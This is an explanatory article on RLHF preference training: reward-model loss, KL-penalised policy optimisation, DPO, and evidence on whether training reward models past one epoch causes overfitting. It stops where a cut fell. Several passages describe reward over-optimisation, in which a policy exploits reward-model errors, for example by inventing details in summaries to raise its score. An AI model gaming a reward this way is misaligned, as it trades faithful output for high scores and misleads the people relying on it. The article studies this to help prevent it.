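# Early stopping and diversity collapse in RLHF: why preference training can overfit in its second epoch

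## How preference training works and three ways it goes wrong

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers adjust how the model responds, using judgements about which of two responses is better. The training data consists of comparisons, or preference pairs, each containing two responses to one prompt and a label that marks the better one. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a 2022 model built to follow instructions, and then for ChatGPT. Many leading chat models since then have been trained with some version of it.

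RLHF uses a second model, called a reward model, to score responses. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model is usually trained for a single pass through the comparisons, because further passes risk overfitting. A language model tuned against the reward model for too long can get higher scores while its responses get worse. Its responses can also become more alike, so that ten requests for a poem produce ten versions of the same poem. These faults have different causes, and a test that detects one can miss another.

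### From a text predictor to a set of comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, a 20-year-old man has his first ever date the next day. He and the girl will cycle for half an hour to the beach. He is nervous and wants tips on what to bring and do. The prompt is his post, and the task is to summarise it in a sentence or two.

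A pretrained model has learned only to continue text. Given the post, it might produce a summary, but it might just as easily add another paragraph of worry or a reply from a stranger. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by training the model on example responses, in this case summaries the posters wrote of their own posts. For each example, training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it.

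The result is a model that summarises competently but not always well. It assigns a probability to every possible summary of the beach post, and each request draws one. The model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called the policy. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and measure how far the policy drifts from it.

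The next step is to collect comparisons. The Stiennon paper prints two model-written summaries of the beach post. Summary A mentions that this is a first ever date, that the pair will cycle, and that the writer is nervous. Summary B mentions a date with a girl the writer met a few days ago, the beach, and the question of what to bring. If a labeller prefers A, that choice is one comparison. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues sped up this work for InstructGPT by asking labellers to rank four to nine responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. Their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a single label is a noisy record of what people in general would choose.

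### The reward model and its loss

To build the reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned model and replace its last layer, which outputs a probability for each possible next token, with a layer that outputs one number. That number is the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. No labeller ever supplies a score, only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

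P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(a)) gives the second form. The difference r(a) − r(b) is the log odds that a labeller prefers a. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73%, and 3 means 95%. Predictions depend only on this difference, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. This is why Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores afterwards so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

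The rule assumes that each response has one hidden quality score and that labellers' choices reflect it with some noise. This assumption fits poorly when people disagree for good reasons, and Lambert calls the rule a useful approximation.

Training then picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For one comparison, write m for the margin, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other one. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's actual choice:

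loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m))

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. It never reaches zero, so training can still lower it a little by widening the margin on the beach post, however large that margin already is. Another pass through the data gives training another chance to widen it.

Developers track this loss on a held-out set, comparisons kept out of training to check whether learning carries over. They also track accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. The loss can change while accuracy stays the same, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, while the loss also depends on its size. If a reward model orders seven of ten held-out comparisons correctly and every margin is 1 in size, the average loss is 0.61. If further training triples every margin without changing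 any order, the loss falls slightly on each correct comparison but rises from 1.31 to 3.05 on each wrong one, and the average rises to 0.95. That is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score, even though accuracy is still 70%.

The rising loss reflects overconfidence. This can cause harm because the next stage uses the scores themselves, not just their ranking.

### Optimising the policy

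In the last stage of RLHF the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm in the early work was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). If the score were the only goal, the policy could drift anywhere the scores were high, including into text unlike anything in the comparisons. So developers subtract a penalty for drift:

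maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) over responses that the policy generates, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

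This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the policy should maximise the average of r(y) − β log(policy(y) / reference(y)). Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns the problem into minimising the average of

log( policy(y) / (reference(y) × exp(r(y) / β)) )

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values over all responses add up to some total Z instead of 1. Dividing it by Z repairs that and changes the expression only by a constant, log Z, which the policy cannot affect. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and the repaired distribution. That is smallest, at zero, when the two are the same, so the best policy is

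policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The solution multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as a belief update in which the reference model is the prior and the exponentiated score is the evidence.

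A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β lets modest differences in score almost entirely determine which response the policy writes. The best policy's odds of writing response A rather than B are the reference model's odds times exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β), so a score advantage of β multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose the reference model writes summary A 20% of the time and summary B 80%, and A scores one point higher. The best policy then writes A 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and above 99.9% with β = 0.1.

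Scores enter the formula only as r/β, so tripling every margin has the same effect on the best policy as cutting β to a third. An overconfident reward model harms the policy by making these margins too large. Two reward models with equal accuracy can therefore lead to very different policies.

The formula gives the optimal policy, but training may not reach it. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too many to compute, so PPO works from samples and moves the policy away from the reference model in small steps. How far the policy moves depends on the number of steps as well as on β.

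Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It solves the formula for the score instead of the policy. The score is then β times the log of the ratio policy/reference, plus a term that cancels whenever two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on the result.

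### What counts as an epoch

An epoch is one full pass through a fixed training set. This definition applies directly to supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and DPO. In the second epoch of reward modelling, the model trains on the same summaries A and B again, with the same label. If the labeller clicked the wrong button, the model trains on that error a second time. Ouyang and colleagues ran 16 epochs of supervised fine-tuning but only one for the reward model, which quickly overfitted with more passes.

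When a labeller ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight comparisons. If developers shuffle all the comparisons together, the reward model trains on each response eight times in a single epoch, so the number of epochs understates how often the text is repeated.

Reinforcement learning reuses prompts but generates a new response each time. InstructGPT's training ran for 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response, on about 31,000 distinct prompts, so a typical prompt came up around eight times. Each time, the policy writes a response from its current distribution and the reward model scores it. The policy has no recorded answer to memorise, but the reward model stays the same, so the policy can exploit any error in it whenever a prompt comes up again.

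PPO adds a third meaning of "epoch". The algorithm collects a batch of scored responses, takes several update steps on it, and then discards it. Each pass over the batch is an inner epoch. InstructGPT split each batch of 512 responses into eight parts and ran one inner epoch per batch. More inner epochs allow more updates from the same responses, but the policy is then learning from text that an older version of it wrote. PPO limits the resulting error by ignoring any further gain once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion in the favoured direction (20% for InstructGPT). A report of "four epochs" of PPO may therefore mean four passes over each temporary batch, without training on any human label a second time.

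### Overfitting, over-optimisation and diversity collapse

A model overfits when it improves on its training data but gets worse on held-out data of the same kind. For example, the training comparisons might include four posts about the seaside where, by luck, the labeller always preferred the summary containing the word "beach". On its second pass, the reward model learns to give extra credit for that word, and its training loss falls while its held-out loss rises. If the developers stop there, the reward model has overfitted, but no policy has been tuned to maximize its faulty scores and no responses have become more alike.

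Over-optimisation occurs when the score being optimised rises while the quality it stands for falls. It can happen even if the reward model hasn't memorised accidents of its training data. Suppose that hurried labellers tend to prefer summaries that sound specific and seldom check the details against the post. This preference appears in both the training and held-out comparisons, so a reward model that learns it does equally well on both. A policy tuned against that reward model then starts to invent details, such as the young man packing a guitar in one summary and worrying about jellyfish in another. The scores rise and the summaries become less faithful, but they are no less varied. According to Lambert, overfitting shows up as a gap between two sets of data on the same task, whereas in over-optimisation the policy does get better at what the reward model measures, but that is an imperfect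 measure of quality.

The third fault, diversity collapse, is a large fall in the variety of a model's responses, either to one prompt or across prompts. It can happen even with a flawless reward model. Suppose the reference model writes ten good summaries of the beach post with equal probability, and the reward model correctly scores the best at 1.00 and the others at 0.95. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes the top summary 15% of the time. With β = 0.01, it writes that summary 94% of the time, leaving 6% for the other nine. Average quality has risen slightly and no comparison has been overfitted, but most of the variety is gone. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective limits this narrowing. Korbak and colleagues show that the policy with the highest expected reward then puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, or shares it among outputs that tie.

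Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution of outputs is useful even in summarisation and translation, where they concede there is a case for wanting only the best output. They say the distribution also carries information about how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor, so methods that draw on many outputs do better. The case for wanting only the best output is weaker for stories or suggestions, since people ask for those several times and hope for different answers.

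In practice, the faults contribute to one another. An overfitted reward model contains accidental errors, and a policy tuned against it can exploit them, in which case overfitting has caused over-optimisation. A policy may also collapse onto one bad response that happens to score well. The faults are even harder to separate in DPO, because the policy itself serves as the reward model and one training run can produce all three. Writers also use the terms loosely. Lambert draws the distinction carefully in one chapter but elsewhere writes of optimisers that "over-fit" to reward models.

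### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending training, or keeping an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), when a held-out measure stops improving. It takes little extra work and in principle applies to every stage described above, but it only helps with problems that the measure can detect. Held-out comparisons can reveal an overfitted reward model, but not the labellers' taste for invented detail, because the comparisons reflect the same taste. Scoring the policy on new prompts with the same reward model doesn't reveal it either, since the scores keep rising as the summaries get worse. Detecting over-optimisation requires a judge that played no part in training, such as a new group of people who check each summary against the post. Even that judge, reading one summary at a time, would approve of the collapsed policy, because its single summary of the beach post is excellent.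 Someone has to draw many responses to the same prompt and compare them to notice that the other nine summaries are gone.

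## What happens to reward models after the first epoch

The best-known warning against a second epoch comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained one reward model with 6 billion parameters on data covering about 33,000 prompts, then used it to train policies of every size. Changing the reward model's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by up to 50% made little difference, but training for more than one epoch clearly worsened the loss on held-out comparisons. The held-out prompts came from users absent from the training set, so memorising particular users' requests could not help. The team reported this result in one sentence without a curve, so we don't know how much the loss worsened or when it began to.

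Other researchers have since trained reward models of similar size for two, three and five epochs, sometimes without harm. Their results are hard to compare because the studies used different data, tuned different shares of the model's weights and measured different things.

### Overfitting within a single pass

The InstructGPT team also saw its reward model overfit within the first epoch, even though each pair came up only once. The team had at first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each response appears in K − 1 of them, so with a ranking of nine, the reward model trained on the same response in up to eight separate updates spread through the epoch.

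The fix was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward model reads each of the nine responses once and gives it a score. The training code computes the loss for all 36 pairs from those nine scores, averages it, and uses the average in a single update:

loss for one prompt = −(average over the K(K − 1)/2 pairs of log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)))

Suppose all nine scores start equal. Each pair then pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down with equal force. The response ranked fifth wins four of its pairs and loses four, so the pushes on its score cancel within the update. Shuffling the pairs would have spread these eight pushes across the epoch, and after each one the model could have learned to link that response's wording to a higher or lower score.

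Grouping also saves computation because the model processes nine responses once each, rather than 72 responses in 36 separate pairs. Ouyang and colleagues report that held-out accuracy and loss both improved a lot, but they give no figures. Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons, so the whole epoch took about 500 updates.

### A learning curve that splits after one epoch

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) published curves in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained reward models from Meta's open 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of 170,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They held out 10% of the comparisons and used batches of 32, so each epoch had about 4,780 updates.

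During the first epoch, the reward model's performance on the training and held-out comparisons rose at nearly the same rate. In later epochs, training performance kept rising, but held-out performance stopped improving and fell slightly. In another experiment, the standard reward model's held-out performance peaked at around update 4,500, shortly before the end of the first epoch. For this dataset and these settings, stopping after one epoch was close to optimal.

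The scores also rose noticeably at around updates 5,000 and 10,000, as one epoch ended and the next began. Training loss fell, but the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses hardly changed. Wang and colleagues call this reward inflation. Higher scores are harmless by themselves, since the loss depends only on differences between scores, but here the extra training had not improved the separation.

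Another measurement does suggest harm. By about update 10,000, most of the probabilities the model gave to the labellers' choices had moved close to 0 or 1, on both training and held-out comparisons. A probability near 0 means the model confidently disagreed with the labeller, which adds heavily to the loss on held-out comparisons. The team went on to use reward models trained for one epoch.

Training reward models for one epoch became common practice. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama 2's reward models, Anthropic's 2022 assistant, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's work on reward overfitting as examples. It also notes that several newer reward models were trained for two or more epochs, and that their developers didn't discuss any tests behind that choice.

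### Two to five epochs with low-rank tuning

Two studies in which further epochs did no visible harm used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices, whereas full tuning adjusts every weight. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the tuned version is W + BA, where B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. The correction has 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. The number 16 is the rank, and a higher rank allows a more complicated correction.

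Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used rank 16 on the 7-billion-parameter version of the original Llama while studying why RLHF makes responses longer. They worked with three datasets:

- WebGPT, with about 18,000 training comparisons between answers to general questions, labelled by people
- Stack, with 100,000 pairs of technical answers ordered by upvotes
- RLCD, with 40,000 machine-made comparisons between dialogue responses

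For most purposes they stopped training when held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. They ran five epochs to follow individual comparisons through training, and reported that held-out accuracy had still not fallen significantly.

Singhal and colleagues give no curve for this and no held-out loss, so the models could have become overconfident while their accuracy held steady. That is less likely because the same analysis recorded the margin on every training comparison from the second epoch to the fifth, and most margins stayed near zero. The models remained unsure about comparisons they had trained on several times. When they were confidently wrong about one, they had nearly always favoured the longer response. A model that had memorised its training labels would show large positive margins on almost every comparison. These models had memorised little, so there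 was little memorised error to damage their held-out predictions.

These reward models were not good, even though their accuracy stayed stable. On WebGPT, the standard model reached 61.5% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for always picking the longer answer, and its scores had a 0.72 correlation with response length. Longer answers also won more often in the held-out data, so the model's reliance on length would never have shown up as a drop in held-out accuracy.

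Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) measured held-out loss in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained models of 2 billion and 7 billion parameters with rank-32 LoRA on up to 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection, setting aside 1% for validation. The loss levelled off during the second epoch and didn't improve in the third, so they chose two epochs. A flat loss is better evidence against overfitting than steady accuracy, because growing overconfidence would have raised the loss.

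Yang and colleagues still limited their fully tuned reward models to one epoch because they considered full tuning more prone to overfitting, but they show no curve to support this. Their LoRA runs also used a learning rate five times as high and batches of 16 comparisons instead of 512, so the same data produced 32 times as many updates per epoch. Any of these choices could explain a difference between the two sets of runs.

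### The epoch experiments in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the number of epochs, and tested them on RewardBench 2, their benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 prompts with several correct answers each, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well there if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. The spread matters for diversity because a reward model that scores "red" far above "green" pushes a policy towards always answering "red".

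The table shows their epoch experiments. Tulu 3 8B SFT is an open model that has been through supervised fine-tuning, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is an open chat model. The Tulu data has 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork data has 80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets.

| Starting model | Data | Learning rate | Average score after 1, 2 and 3 epochs | Ties score after 1, 2 and 3 epochs |
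|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2, 60.1, 60.0 | 45.5, 48.8, 50.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0, 63.5, 61.9 | 51.7, 56.1, 58.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6, 52.9, 49.8 | 40.3, 35.8, 31.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6, 66.7, 66.1 | 53.7, 57.5, 50.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4, 63.7, 62.2 | 47.5, 62.4, 58.5 |

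A second epoch raised the average in four of the five settings, and a third never raised it further. Some of these changes are too small to trust, such as the 0.3-point gain for Qwen, because two pairs of reward models elsewhere in the study differ by about one point despite having identical listed settings. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points at the two lower learning rates on Tulu data are less likely to be chance, as is the loss of 5.8 points over three epochs at the highest rate.

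The learning rate seems to decide whether a second epoch helps. Multiplying it by the number of epochs gives a rough idea of how far training could move the weights. In the nine runs that trained the Tulu model on Tulu data, the average score rises from 57.2 at the smallest product to 63.5 at 6 × 10⁻⁶, then falls steadily to 49.8 at the largest. Three epochs at the lowest rate and one epoch at three times that rate both end at 60.0. At the highest rate, the model was already past its best after one epoch. This suggests that a low learning rate leaves a reward model undertrained after one epoch, and a second epoch completes the training.

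The benchmark does not test for overfitting in the strict sense, because its prompts and labels differ in kind from the training data. It also depends mostly on which response scores highest, so tripling every score would not change the result. A second epoch could therefore raise the benchmark score while also raising the loss on held-out comparisons from the training collection.

Malik and colleagues also put some of the reward models to use. In one test, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked one. In the other, they used PPO to train a policy against the reward model, then averaged the policy's results over nine tasks. Four pairs of reward models differed only in the number of epochs:

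| Starting model and data | Learning rate | Epochs compared | Result when picking from 16 | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RL, both datasets | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 and 2 | 51.7 and 52.4 | 59.9 and 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 and 2 | 49.2 and 50.0 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 and 3 | 52.2 and 51.2 | 60.1 and 59.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 and 3 | 51.5 and 48.0 | 60.7 and 60.2 |

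The clearest effect is a 3.5-point drop when the reward model picks from 16 responses after three epochs of training at the highest learning rate. In every pair, the reward model trained for more epochs gave slightly worse PPO results, but reward models with identical listed settings also gave results 0.8 and 1.3 points apart. Malik and colleagues conclude that extra epochs don't inherently hurt the policy. But their PPO figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they wouldn't show whether a policy trained against an overfitted reward model improved at first and then got worse.

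### What separates the cases

| Study | Reward model | Training data | Tuning | Measured | After the first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 6B | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Full | Held-out loss | Clearly worse |
| Wang and colleagues | 7B | 153,000 comparisons | Presumably full | Held-out performance | Flat, then slightly worse |
| Singhal and colleagues | 7B | 18,000 to 100,000 comparisons | LoRA, rank 16 | Held-out accuracy | No significant fall in five epochs |
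| Yang and colleagues | 2B and 7B | Up to 400,000 comparisons | LoRA, rank 32 | Held-out loss | Level from the second epoch |
| Malik and colleagues | 7B and 8B | 80,000 or 270,000 comparisons | Presumably full | Benchmark score | Better or worse, depending mainly on learning rate |

There is direct evidence that two conditions affect overfitting, the learning rate and repetition within an epoch, because researchers changed each while holding most other things fixed. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% hardly mattered, but Malik and colleagues tested a much wider, twentyfold range. InstructGPT's developers removed the repetition within an epoch by grouping each prompt's comparison pairs together.

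The evidence that LoRA prevents overfitting after the first epoch is circumstantial. Both LoRA studies found no harm from further training, and a small correction to frozen weights plausibly can't memorise much. But the reward models in RewardBench 2 also improved in their second epoch, apparently with full tuning. None of the five studies compared LoRA with full tuning on the same model and the same comparisons while tracking held-out loss over several epochs.

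Model size explains little here, since nearly all of these reward models have between 6 and 8 billion parameters, but it may matter over a wider range. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that in ordinary pretraining on repeated text, larger models reach their lowest validation loss in fewer epochs. For a model of fixed size, the minimum still came only after roughly 9 to 14 epochs. Reward models may reach theirs sooner because each comparison supplies a single label, while pretraining supplies a target at every token, but this is a guess.

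Wrong labels may also explain why held-out accuracy falls as training continues. Wang and colleagues used the average margin from ten reward models to identify comparisons that were probably mislabeled. When they excluded these and trained only on comparisons with strong preferences, held-out accuracy no longer fell. But when they trained on just the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, training loss dropped quickly towards zero while held-out loss rose. Overconfidence can therefore develop even when most labels are right.

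## Why seeing a comparison twice can do harm

In the first epoch, a reward model trains on each comparison before that comparison's label has affected its weights. By the second epoch, the label has already changed them. The loss formula and the data are the same, but training no longer reliably improves the model's predictions of new labels.

### What changes at the epoch boundary

Developers want to lower the population loss, the average loss over all the comparisons that the same users and labellers could produce. They can only compute the loss on a sample, so each update uses a gradient from a small batch. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the update moves the weights the other way. Write L(w) for the population loss of a model with weights w, and z for a comparison drawn at random. If w does not depend on z, then

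average over z of gradient(w, z) = gradient of L(w)

A fresh comparison gives a noisy estimate of the right direction for an update, with errors that cancel on average. *Why Does Multi-Epoch Training Help?* (2021) explains that the model's weights are independent of the comparisons only in the first epoch. After that, the weights depend on the comparisons already seen, so the errors no longer cancel on average and the updates fit the loss on this particular sample, including its accidental features.

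Independence also makes the training loss reliable during the first epoch, because the model scores each comparison before it trains on the label. Lettich and Gupta (2026) call such training prequential in *Beyond One Epoch*. Because the first-epoch loss is reliable, Wang and colleagues' training and held-out curves separated only after that epoch.

The damage from a second pass can be severe in theory. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied the simplest training algorithm on convex losses, which have no misleading local minima. With n examples and a step size of about 1/√n, one pass leaves the population loss above its minimum by an amount of order 1/√n, which shrinks as the data grows. They proved that after one more pass the excess can be a constant, however much data there is.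 From the second pass on, the worst-case excess is of order

1/(ηT) + η√T

where η is the step size and T the number of updates. The first term is the cost of training too little, and the second is the cost of reusing data. With η = 1/√n and T = 2n, the first term is tiny and the second is about 1.4. A smaller step size reduces the second term, which fits the finding in *RewardBench 2* that a second epoch helped at low learning rates and hurt at a high one.

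This theorem describes a worst case. The proof builds a loss with sharp corners and about 500 parameters per example, designed so that the first pass records the sample in the weights and later updates use that record to reach a bad solution. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave the case of smooth losses open, and their theorem assumes a convex loss, which a reward model does not have. The theorem shows that the guarantee for the first pass does not extend to the second, but whether the second pass does harm depends on what the sample contains that new data would not.

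### Labels that a second person would not repeat

One such thing is noise in the labels. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Take a comparison that one person has labelled, and suppose the reward model gives it a margin of m in favour of that person's choice. If a second person labels the same comparison, the expected loss is

0.726 × log(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.274 × log(1 + exp(m))

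The slope of this expression is σ(m) − 0.726, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = 0.726, which is a margin of m = ln(0.726/0.274) = 0.97. The table shows what happens if training pushes the margin past this value.

| Margin | Loss on the recorded label | Expected loss on a second person's label | Accuracy on the second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | No prediction |
| 0.97 | 0.320 | 0.587 | 72.6% |
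| 3 | 0.049 | 0.871 | 72.6% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.377 | 72.6% |

Training loss improves with each row of the table. But beyond a margin of about 2.1, the model predicts the second person's choice worse than a model that scores every response the same, and this doesn't show up in accuracy.

During the first epoch, disagreement between labellers keeps the margin from growing indefinitely. Suppose the model has reached a margin of 0.97 on comparisons between a summary that mentions the beach and one that does not. A fresh comparison pushes the margin up with a force of 1 − σ(0.97) ≈ 0.27 if its label agrees with the model's preference, and down with a force of about 0.73 if it disagrees. About 73% of the labels agree, so the pushes cancel on average. In the second epoch, a model that can tell these comparisons apart can lower its loss by moving the margin on each one towards its recorded label,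 so the disagreement no longer holds the margins at 0.97.

The 72.6% figure is an average, and the best margin varies between comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. If people split evenly on a comparison, the best margin is 0, and any other margin raises the expected loss.

Noise does much less damage to the ranking of responses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted the labels in a public dataset and trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on them for five epochs. With half the labels random, the score on the benchmark RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.757, and with every label random it fell to 0.532, close to chance. RewardBench, like its successor RewardBench 2, would not detect growth in margins. Still, ranking this well after five epochs on half-random labels is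 hard to reconcile with the idea that noise alone makes a second epoch ruinous.

### The three-armed bandit

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) trace the problem to comparisons that the data barely covers. They replace the language model with a bandit, a standard toy problem in which a player chooses among a few options, called arms, each with its own reward. Each arm stands for a response, and the reward model is a list with one score per arm.

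Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have 0. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so arm 1 beats either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of arms 1 and 2, but only one of arms 1 and 3.

The thousand comparisons contain about 731 wins for arm 1 and 269 losses. The wins push the fitted margin up and the losses push it down, so it settles near ln(731/269) = 1, which is correct. The single comparison between arms 1 and 3 has no opposing label. If arm 1 won, the loss is log(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₃))), which keeps falling as r₁ − r₃ grows, so the best fit makes the margin infinite. If arm 3 won, which happens 27% of the time, the best fit scores arm 3 infinitely higher than arm 1. Overfitting to that one comparison then causes over-optimisation, because a policy that maximises the fitted score always chooses arm 3 and earns nothing.

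More data doesn't remove the problem if coverage stays this uneven. For any sample size n above 500, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-armed bandit in which, on average, one of the n comparisons involves arm 3. The sample contains exactly one such comparison with a probability of at least 36%, and arm 3 wins it with a probability of at least 26%. So there is at least a 9% chance that fitting the data fully makes the population loss arbitrarily large. If the proportions of the comparisons instead stay fixed as n grows, every pair eventually has enough labels and the fitted scores converge to the true ones.

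Stopping early helps because the scores of rarely compared arms have barely moved. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, then after one gradient step over the whole dataset

r(a) − r(b) = α × [(wins of a − losses of a) − (wins of b − losses of b)]

where α is the step size. Suppose arm 3 won its only comparison. Arm 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, a balance of 461. Arm 2's balance is −462 and arm 3's is 1. Arm 1 is well ahead, as it should be, and arm 3 stays near zero because it has only one win to its name. The size of the gaps is wrong, since it depends on α, but the policy picks the right arm.

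The analogy is limited because a neural network is not a list of separate scores. In most preference datasets, nearly every response appears in only one or a few comparisons. If each response were an arm, almost all the arms would be rare and the model could predict nothing about new responses. Real reward models can, because they use the same weights to score every response, so a label on one summary changes the scores of similar ones. It is better to think of the arms as features of responses, some common and others seen once or twice.

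The bandit also overfits too slowly to explain why a reward model should deteriorate as soon as its second epoch begins. Each visit to the single comparison moves arm 3's score less than the visit before, because the updates shrink as the margin grows. With arm 1 fixed and a step size of 1, the margin takes about 20 passes to reach 3 and about 150 to reach 5. The bandit does explain why the margin has no stopping point.

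### Iterative data smoothing as a test

If unsupported labels do the damage, weakening them should prevent it. Zhu and colleagues designed a method that does this, called iterative data smoothing. Each comparison has a label y, which starts at 1 if the labeller preferred response a and 0 if the labeller preferred b. After each epoch of training, the method moves the label towards the model's own prediction:

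new y = (1 − β) × old y + β × σ(r(a) − r(b))

The next epoch trains on the new label, which is a soft label, meaning a probability rather than 0 or 1. Suppose β = 0.7 and the recorded label is 1. If the rest of the data supports that label and the model gives it a probability of 80%, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, and the best margin for it is 1.8. If the model gives it only 30%, the new label is 0.51 and the best margin is nearly zero, so the new label barely favours the response the labeller chose.

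In the bandit, the method works because scores and labels move at different speeds. Scores move at a rate of α × (number of comparisons of the pair)/n, while every label moves at rate β. Zhu and colleagues' simulation uses n = 60 comparisons, α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. At these settings, a pair compared 50 times has a score rate of about 0.008, so its margin settles before its labels change much. A pair compared once has a score rate of about 0.0002, so its label drifts to one half before its margin has changed much.

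They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on prompts and responses from HH-RLHF. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and sampled new labels from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. The held-out loss began to rise after one to two epochs of ordinary training, but with iterative data smoothing it kept falling until it levelled off.

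Zhu and colleagues also trained policies against the reward models, using each one's checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so the ordinary reward model had the benefit of early stopping. By the 6-billion-parameter model's scores, the policy trained against it still got worse after a few thousand steps, while the policy trained against the smoothed model kept improving. On a second dataset, of summaries, ordinary training barely reduced the reward model's accuracy, yet the gap between the two policies was again large.

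These results support the diagnosis only in part. Zhu and colleagues restored the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch because a bad set of labels could otherwise harm the model, and this alone would hide some deterioration. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of rare comparisons from that of common ones with noisy labels, because smoothing weakens both. The method still depends on stopping in time, because in the bandit with unlimited data the scores stop changing only when they are all equal. A variant that can settle at the true scores overfitted and did worse in preliminary experiments.

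Soft labels are not complete protection either. Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, trains its reward model on them and still avoids a second pass over the same data. *Command A* (2025) reports that repeating the data caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance", which it attributes to memorisation.

### Recognising a comparison after one exposure

The second epoch can do harm only if the model can recognize a comparison from thousands of updates earlier. Language models are very good at this.

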